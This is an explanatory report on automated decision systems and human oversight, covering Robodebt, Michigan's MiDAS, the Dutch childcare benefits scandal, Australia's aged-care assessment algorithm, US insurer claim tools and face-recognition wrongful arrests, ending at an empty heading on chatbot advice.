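Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, gave the first warning in late 2014, advising that averaging might not be consistent with a statute based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, was briefed that the plan would need new legislation. He authorised officials to develop the plan further. The proposal that reached a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was necessary and that the method of assessing income would not change. The committee approved it on 25 March.

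In September 2016 the department increased the number of letters to 20,000 a week. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, explained the averaging error in a letter to the human services minister. By January newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. One story was about a young man's suicide. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, and later resumed it. The Royal Commission judged that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

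Claimants who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Murphy counted about 29 decisions up to May 2017 in which the tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The department corrected those debts, did not appeal, and kept using averaging on everyone else, so a successful appeal helped the claimant but did not make the department answer for the method. The department could continue quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

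The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers the federal government, came closer. When his office began examining the scheme's legality in early 2017, the Department of Social Services gave it a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, which cited no statute or case. The office pressed for earlier advice and received the 2014 opinion, along with a false explanation that officials had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

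In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department neither had it finalised nor acted on it. Two Federal Court cases, brought in 2019 by recipients Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, stopped the scheme. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and eight days later it consented to a declaration that Amato's debt was invalid. This was five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the newspaper reports.

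### How many people, and how much money

Published totals for Robodebt range from under 400,000 people to almost 650,000. Most of the differences arise because the figures count different groups.

| Number of people | Who they are |
|---|---|
| About 648,000 | Everyone in the class action, including some 202,000 whom the 2021 settlement gave no money, largely because their debts rested on payslips or similar evidence |
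| About 433,000 | People against whom the government unlawfully asserted debts using averaging, totalling at least A$1.763 billion |
| About 381,000 | Those among the 433,000 who had paid, or had money taken from them, totalling about A$751 million |

These are the Federal Court's figures. The Royal Commission gave slightly lower sums, A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts and A$746 million in refunds, but the same number of people, 381,000. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* gives A$721 million for refunds, which matches the government's first estimate in May 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims without defining the group. The best figure for the number of people with unlawful debts is 433,000. The A$1.763 billion already includes the A$751 million,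 so the two shouldn't be added together.

Nobody knows what share of the 433,000 people owed nothing. Some had been overpaid, which the department could later show from payslips. All the debts were unlawful because averaging could not establish them, but this does not mean every recipient had reported correctly.

The 2021 settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, mainly in place of interest on the money the government had held. Murphy called Robodebt a "shameful chapter", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

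The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), two members of the class action sought to reopen the case, arguing that the earlier settlement was no longer fair given the new evidence. In June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set it aside and approved a new one, worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the A$112 million. He also let the claimants add a claim of misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that an official exceeded their powers and caused harm, and either knew that they were acting unlawfully and would likely cause harm or was recklessly indifferent to both. Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known. No court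 has tried it, and the government admitted no liability.

A$475 million of the new money is for compensation, but the litigation funder will take A$35 million of that. People whose money the government took under an unlawful debt can receive a fixed A$1,750. Those who never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for psychiatric injury. Some relatives of people whose deaths the debts contributed to can also claim. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the first individual payments in mid-2028, up to 12 years after those people received their letters.

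The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in debts, so most of it appears to be money the government was never entitled to collect. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

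In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared what unemployed workers and employers had reported. Steve Gray, a lawyer who represented claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that when the two did not match, the system issued a fraud finding "without any human intervention". The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus repayment, so someone accused of receiving US$1,000 too much would owe US$5,000 before interest.

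One of its rules was much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them evenly across the weeks. A worker who earned US$6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned US$500 a week throughout, including the weeks when she claimed benefit. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in one batch of cases to this averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

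MiDAS also went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud, which requires intent as well as an overpayment. According to the federal appeals court that later heard one of the lawsuits, the system sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and determined that they had committed fraud if they did not answer within ten days. As in Australia, people had to rebut a claim they might not have seen. Some cases went back to 2007, according to Government Technology, and a contractor had told the agency that the original documents for converted cases were often no longer available.

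Michigan's first review covered 22,427 unemployment fraud findings made by computer alone and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes a later, larger review of 62,784 findings that people had not appealed against. Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent.

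The cases that reached investigators may have differed from the start, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent does not prove that investigators halved the error rate. Many accusations were still false even when an investigator was involved. The agency also stated that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The error rates of 85 and 93 per cent therefore refer to accusations of fraud, and do not mean that the same share of people had been paid correctly.

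The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, after nearly two years, as lawsuits and federal scrutiny increased. Many of the accused waited far longer for a correction. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement in one lawsuit to halt collections until staff had reviewed each case, the Associated Press (2017) reported. By August 2017 the agency was refunding US$20.8 million. By 2016 the fund that received its penalties and interest had grown to about US$155 million, from a little over US$3 million in 2011, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators had just taken US$10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

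The accused received no damages under the 2017 agreement. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, had begun in the state courts in 2015. The agency fought it for seven years, arguing first that the claims were too late and then that the state could not be sued for damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled that October for US$20 million.

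Another federal suit, *Cahoo v. SAS*, named individual officials and three contractors: Fast Enterprises, SAS Institute and CSG Government Solutions. In 2019 the appeals court let a due process claim against the officials proceed because the right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was already well established. Michigan, not the companies, paid the US$20 million in the state case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

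The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. It pays in advance and settles the account afterwards, so parents may have to pay money back. From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to select applications for its staff to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had received a high score.

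One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The following year it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Non-Dutch parents were more likely to be checked, and so more likely to face the consequences of a check.

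The tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law, not the model, determined how much parents owed. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and fallen €200 short on its own share could have to return the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

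The model also did not select all the victims. The best-known group, in a case called CAF 11, used a childcare agency in Eindhoven that a fraud team was investigating. In 2014 tax officials decided to stop the benefits of about 300 of these families as a group, before establishing whether each one had done anything wrong. Australia's process lacked an inquiry by a compliance officer, whereas Dutch staff did handle the files, but nobody asked whether ruining a family was a proportionate response to a missing receipt.

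Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, but by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. An error rate like Michigan's would mean little here, because many of the debts were correct under the law as the courts then interpreted it.

The tax authority had clear warnings by 2017. That March, one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had treated the CAF 11 parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not act on her memo, which became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also publicly recommended compensating the parents. The newsrooms *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept investigating, as did the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading more than two years after Palmen's warning. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed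 ministers, officials, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

### Who lost a job, and who faced charges

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, the heaviest political consequence in any of the three cases. The resignation had limited practical effect because an election was due in March anyway, and Mark Rutte won it and remained prime minister. Parents whom the state recognised as victims could receive at least €30,000, far more than the fixed payments in Australia. The finance ministry asked prosecutors to look into discrimination and extortion at the tax authority. Prosecutors declined to bring charges in 2021, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for this kind of work and partly because they found no criminal conduct by individual officials.

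In Michigan, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, moved to "special projects" (Associated Press, 2017). The people who had faced criminal charges were claimants, and the state dropped its cases against 186 of them in July 2017 (WKAR, 2017).

Australia held the most thorough inquiries. The Royal Commission referred six people, Morrison and five senior officials, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, hundreds of people complained, and an inspector found the decision flawed because the anti-corruption commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner took over a new investigation.

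She published her findings on 11 March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared the other four of corruption and referred nobody for prosecution.

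An anti-corruption investigator can compel people to answer even when the answers incriminate them, but prosecutors generally cannot use those answers against them. This helps investigators discover what happened but makes it harder to punish anyone for it. Key admissions by Withnell and Wilson were therefore inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

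Two investigations reached different findings about Morrison because they asked different questions. The Royal Commission found that he had "allowed Cabinet to be misled", because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared within a few weeks. The anti-corruption body accepted that he could rely on his department's advice. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026) quotes his response that "the departmental advice and warranties provided to ministers were wrong". The findings are compatible because a minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without being corrupt. Morrison was criticised for failing in his duty, but neither finding carried a penalty.

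Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services, resigned from a later defence post in July 2023. In 2024, the Public Service Commissioner found that she and 11 other current or former officials had breached the code of conduct. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account in 2017, just after her maternity leave, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

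### Was it the software, or the decision to ignore the warnings?

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argued that "it is not the machine that failed" but human judgement about what the machine could do. Robodebt's early history supports her. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff carried out the steps but still used tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied. Averaging an irregular income gives the same wrong answer whether a clerk or a computer does it. The online system had other faults, such as deleting income that people had declared and counting some employers twice, but fixing them would not have made averaging lawful.

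With automation, an unlawful shortcut that the department had previously used only in limited circumstances became standard for hundreds of thousands of people. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed 43 years to complete the first 866,857 reviews. The forecast savings depended on avoiding that work, but the officers who would have done it were also the people best placed to notice that the debts made no sense.

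Of the roughly 433,000 people with unlawful Robodebt debts, 99,404 had received theirs through the online system by late January 2017. That count omits the manual phase, so the share is approximate, but perhaps three-quarters of the victims received their debts after the problem was public knowledge. If the government had heeded its lawyers in 2014, no one would have received an unlawful debt. This suggests that the decision to ignore legal advice and complaints caused more of the harm than the code did.

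Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticisms of averaging influenced one of the rulings against it, doubts that the reforms since then go deep enough. His *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* finds better protection for individual rights but little change to the structural causes. Australia has also not yet completed the law on automated decisions that the Royal Commission recommended.

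The same conclusion fits Michigan less well. The system ran without human involvement for under two years, and it was designed to treat a mismatch in the records as proof of dishonesty. A person who had to ask each worker for an explanation could have caught many of those errors, although the 44 per cent reversal rate shows that adding an investigator did not guarantee a correct decision. In the Netherlands, removing nationality from the model would have made the checks less discriminatory. But as long as the all-or-nothing rule remained, choosing files at random would only have changed which families were ruined.

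## What happens when staff cannot, or do not, overrule the software?

Robodebt's planners removed the officers who used to check each debt. When the Australian government automated decisions about home care for older people, it kept the staff. But since 1 November 2025 an algorithm has set each person's level of funding, and trained assessors cannot change it even if they think it is wrong. In the United States, doctors at health insurers, benefits staff and police detectives could overrule software, but some of them seldom did.

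### How Australia's tool sorts people

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme of subsidised care for older people who live in their own homes. It has eight classifications for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2026), so a person's classification determines how much help they can get.

An assessor visits or phones the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a computerised questionnaire. She can add one or more of 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm turns the answers into a classification, and another puts the person in a priority category. A second member of staff, the assessment delegate, then formally makes the decision.

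The department's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describe three layers in the classification algorithm. The first covers what the person can and cannot do, and the second covers how well their existing help meets those needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and support. Suppose two women both need help to shower. They are alike on the first layer but differ on the second if one has a daughter who helps every morning and the other lives alone. If both live alone, they might still differ on the third because one has another condition that complicates her care.

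The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the tool a "rules-based algorithm", which is only partly right. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, set out the first two layers but not the regression equations that make up the third. The tool therefore combines written rules with conventional statistics, and is closer to Ofqual's exam formula than to a language model.

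Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials confirmed this at a Senate hearing in April 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The notes help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding. If something important about a person doesn't fit any of the tool's set questions, it cannot affect her funding.

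### Why the assessors lost their override

Assessors could override the algorithm when the department first tested the tool in 2022, with actors playing the older people. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that the decision to remove override was "made by government", and the committee heard that it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Many assessors still expected to be able to override the tool. One member of the tool's design group, the consultant Lynda Henderson, called the final version a betrayal of what the group intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

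The department's papers show that the people who had to apply the change were told about it late. Officials were still settling their "dot points on override" in mid-October 2025. They planned to send the revised manual on 31 October, the day before the new system started, and wrote a script for phone calls to the assessment organisations. One question in the accompanying briefing began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors would use their judgement when filling in the tool.

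The override function stayed in the software because staff still need it to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care. Anyone who uses it must enter a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach".

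Officials said the law left them no choice, because section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each classification. Scarr objected in *Senate Speech*, a senator's address from March 2026, that the section contains nothing about overriding. On a plain reading, the department's argument is stronger, because a rule that fixes who belongs at each level leaves no room for a different answer. But the government chose this restriction when it wrote the Rules.

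### The case for consistency

At the hearing, Pugh mainly argued that the old system gave people with similar needs very different amounts of care, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, about 20 to 25 per cent of the packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the figure reached 60 per cent. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds from the old packages, which he took as a sign that some recipients had received more than they needed.

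The first of these figures is good evidence, because regional differences in age and health are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they cannot find a care worker.

The algorithm gives the same classification whenever it receives the same answers, which no group of human assessors could do. But assessors may still record different answers, and they do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. A consistent classification can also be wrong. If the equations give too little weight to dementia, they will underfund people with dementia in every region equally.

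The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the government meant the tool to produce consistent assessments, but considers that many of the programme's features, including the tool and the fees people pay, also ration care and limit public spending. These aims can conflict. Assessors would mostly use a power to override the tool to ask for more money, so a government trying to control costs has a reason to remove that power even if assessors are usually right.

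### What did the trials test?

When people questioned the algorithm's accuracy, the department usually answered that it had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. In a report among the released papers, the consultancy Taylor Fry judged whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system that would at first run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It said its opinion was limited in an important way by the possibility that a person would still make the final decision. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that person.

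Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the incontinence or depression scales, probably because few met the criteria for them.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues more broadly that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. This is less serious than it sounds, because an assessor uses only the tests that a case calls for, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The article's stronger objection is that nobody has published a study of how well these combined assessments predict the services people turn out to need.

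Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that officials' evidence to the Senate showed the government never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. The department says that 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 real ones in 2024–25 informed its design. Both accounts can be true. The department tested the questions and used the answers to adjust the algorithm, but the earlier trials did not test the final version with its results binding on staff.

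### Nearly a thousand requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a classification can ask the department to review it within 28 days. Liao counts 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. It is unclear when the count ended. Batt, an opposition MP, gives the same number for the first five months alone in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, while Liao gives it alongside figures for early June. Depending on the end date, requests arrived at between 10 and 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Some of the increase may reflect anger about the new programme's fees or confusion about its rules, since much else changed in November along with the algorithm.

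By early June the department had finalised 606 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

The department changed 132 decisions, which was 22 per cent of all the decisions in this group and 59 per cent of the 224 that it either affirmed or changed. Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have been wrongly assessed. The breakdown also does not show how many of these changes came from correcting an assessor's answers. The proportion had looked much lower two months earlier, when Pugh told the April hearing that 24 of the first 181 finalised reviews had led to a different decision.

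Other evidence of errors consists of individual cases. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026) described a man who died after the system had rated him a low priority. Such cases show that the system can fail badly, but not how often. The tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent the cases of people with motor neurone disease were, though the disease can disable a person within months, so in June the government created a separate priority pathway for them.

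Officials also blamed the assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. An assessor who disagrees with a classification can change it only by changing their answers, and HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) includes one assessor's account of doing this to get clients a better result. This may help the client, but it hides the disagreement. The department says it uses the tool's results to refine the algorithm, and adjusted answers make the algorithm look right when it has gone wrong. If assessors could override the classification and give a written reason, the department would learn of the error.

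At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessment delegates were for if they could not change anything. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that they were a "check and balance" because they confirmed that the answers accurately described the person. That checks the data entry, but the delegate's approval of the classification is nominal review. Officials could not tell the committee how often delegates had challenged a result.

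### The Ombudsman and the Senate

Officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office over Robodebt in 2017. In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation into the aged-care assessment system, and published the report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Staff could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how the system turned answers into results.

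The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. In the first, the Commission said that people should have a route to review and an explanation in plain language, and that agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available. In the second, it said that a public body should monitor and audit automated decisions. An official had discussed the first recommendation in an email of 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch, and wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model".

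A year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are partly true. Anyone with the regression equations could follow the calculation, but the department had not published them, so the tool was as opaque to outsiders as a neural network. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that experts could use it to reproduce a result.

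The investigation criticised how the department runs the system. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many were wrong, so its criticism would still apply if most classifications were right. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it.

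The Senate had already voted for something similar. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors overturn results that understated a person's needs or priority. Her bill would also have required decision notices to explain how staff had used the tool, and given people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor party against. The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and it had not become law by the time of the Ombudsman's report. On 19 August the Senate went further and backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate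 rejection of automated aged care assessments*, but such a motion does not bind the government.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and make people wait around five months longer for care. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. They also fit badly with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Overriding a few results should cost little, so if the bill would cost billions, the government must expect assessors to disagree with the algorithm often, or to be far too generous. The government could use its figures on level-four packages to argue that assessors would be too generous, but it would need to show that they are wrong when they disagree with the algorithm.

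Instead of the bill, the government has made narrower changes. Since June, delegates have been able to return an assessment to the assessor if they find an error in it. Rae also promised that they would be able to refer difficult cases to the head of the department, who could depart from the algorithm's result. The government expects this route, which is for exceptional circumstances, to open in January 2027. Somebody will then be able to override the algorithm for the first time, but that person is far removed from the client and a delegate must first refer the case. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

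The Senate committee's November 2026 interim report called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, a short summary by the physician Yesil (2026). The committee linked flawed scoring to severe delays and to people entering hospitals or residential homes too early. Yesil correctly adds that allowing overrides would not repair the algorithm, which matters most for people whose assessor doesn't notice anything wrong.

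### American insurers and the speed of a signature

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, covers many older people through Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private companies to insure them. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The program compared the patient with records of millions of earlier patients. Public descriptions do not make clear how much it relies on machine learning.

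In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died brought a class action, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used length-of-stay estimates from a program called nH Predict to cut off care that doctors had recommended, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who did not follow them. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the news site STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the estimate, and later within 1 per cent. On an estimated stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide coverage. It describes nH Predict as a guide for planning care and says that its doctors make the decisions under Medicare's rules.

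Newspapers have often repeated the families' claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure is the families' estimate of how often patients who appealed against a denial won. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, so out of 10,000 denials, 20 people would appeal and 18 would win. The successful appeals suggest that something was wrong with those 18 decisions, but they are a poor guide to the other 9,980 because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

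In February 2025 a federal judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the families' claims but let them pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told customers that its clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the families could argue that the company broke a promise by leaving those decisions to software. He did not rule on whether it had done so. The best official evidence is a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise coincided with greater automation and with naviHealth's growing role, but the figures alone cannot show that either caused it.

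Cigna, another large insurer, used a system called PxDx, which checked claims against a fixed list and needed no machine learning. If a doctor ordered a test for a diagnosis that was not on the list for that test, the system marked the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor then had to sign the denial. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) cites internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that they could sign off 50 claims in ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

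Cigna answered that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for low-cost procedures that let it pay doctors faster, and that patients had usually already received the care. A fixed list may well give the right result for most routine claims. But Cigna had a doctor sign each denial, and nobody can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. Customers sued in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue.

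The US government has since brought similar software into traditional Medicare, which pays medical bills directly and has seldom required advance approval. A pilot called WISeR began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run through 2031. Private companies use AI to screen requests for procedures the government has listed as prone to waste or fraud, and they earn a share of the spending they prevent. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. Cigna's doctors were also licensed, so this requirement will protect patients only if the clinicians have time to read the file and lose nothing by approving the request.

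### Veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays compensation to veterans with disabilities connected to their service. In late 2021 it began testing software on claims about high blood pressure. The software searches a veteran's medical records for blood pressure readings and prescriptions and compiles them for a staff member, who decides the claim. The department reported that claims that had taken more than 100 days could now take about two days, and it extended the software to other conditions.

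This design is more cautious than Cigna's. The software gathers evidence using rules that people wrote, and the department said the software would not deny claims on its own. The risk is that the software will miss evidence, such as a reading from a private doctor in a scanned letter. Staff have production targets, so someone who searches the whole file for missing evidence falls behind a colleague who accepts the summary. The department checks a sample of finished claims for errors, which should catch some of these omissions. The targets are a reason for concern, but they do not prove that staff are approving summaries without reading further.

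### Arrests that began with a face match

Face recognition depends on machine learning. The police submit a picture of a suspect, often a blurred frame from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database of driving licence or police photographs. It always ranks some faces as the closest, even when the suspect is not in the database.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. The software had matched a frame from the shop's camera with his old driving licence photograph. The report that detectives received had a printed warning that the match was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. The detectives then showed his photograph, with five others, to a security contractor who had seen the theft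 only on video. She picked him out, and the police treated this as confirmation.

The identification of Williams was hardly independent of the face match. The software had searched millions of photographs for one that resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the six photographs with the video was likely to choose Williams. The same thing can happen to a real eyewitness. In 2023 the victim of a carjacking in Detroit picked out Porcha Woodruff from photographs after a face match. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when the police arrested her, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

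*The Washington Post*'s investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records gave enough detail had arrested people after a face match without other evidence linking them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because many departments do not tell defendants that they used the software. No reliable error rate exists. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if officers used it alone, but he based that figure on an impression rather than a test.

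Detroit paid Williams US$300,000 in a settlement in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need other evidence that the person may have committed the crime before they show a witness the photograph.

### What the reviewers lacked

In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) cites a British parliamentary committee that wanted reviewers to be informed and independent. Crick adds that reviewers also need enough time, practical power and permission to act on their judgement.

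Australia's assessors do not have permission to overrule the algorithm. They have met the client, and a complex assessment can take three hours, so a lack of time or information is not the main problem. A change in the law could quickly restore their authority, but it would not give them the department's data on how the algorithm treats other people.

Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve any claim, but not the time to open the files and learn which ones they should approve. At UnitedHealth, if the families' allegations are true, staff had both the authority and the information but faced a penalty for disagreeing with the software's estimate. A penalty is harder for an outsider to detect than a rule against overriding, because the company can truthfully say that its staff are free to depart from the estimate. The evidence on veterans' claims and on WISeR does not yet establish that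 review is nominal, but production targets could make it so for veterans' claims, and payment by savings could do the same for WISeR.

These explanations fit the Detroit detectives less well. They had the match for months before they arrested Williams, they had a printed warning not to rely on it, and nobody required them to agree with it. They lacked independent evidence but could have looked for it, for instance by checking where he was on the day of the theft. Automation bias may explain part of this, and experiments have measured how strong it is. The department's rules mattered too, because until the settlement an officer could arrest someone based on a face match without having to find other evidence.

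## How often do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Nobody knows how many false face matches Detroit's detectives caught before they missed the ones that led to arrests. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors and measuring how often people notice them. The results vary so much with the task, the reviewer and how the machine's advice is presented that no general catch rate exists.

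### Wrong advice from chatbots

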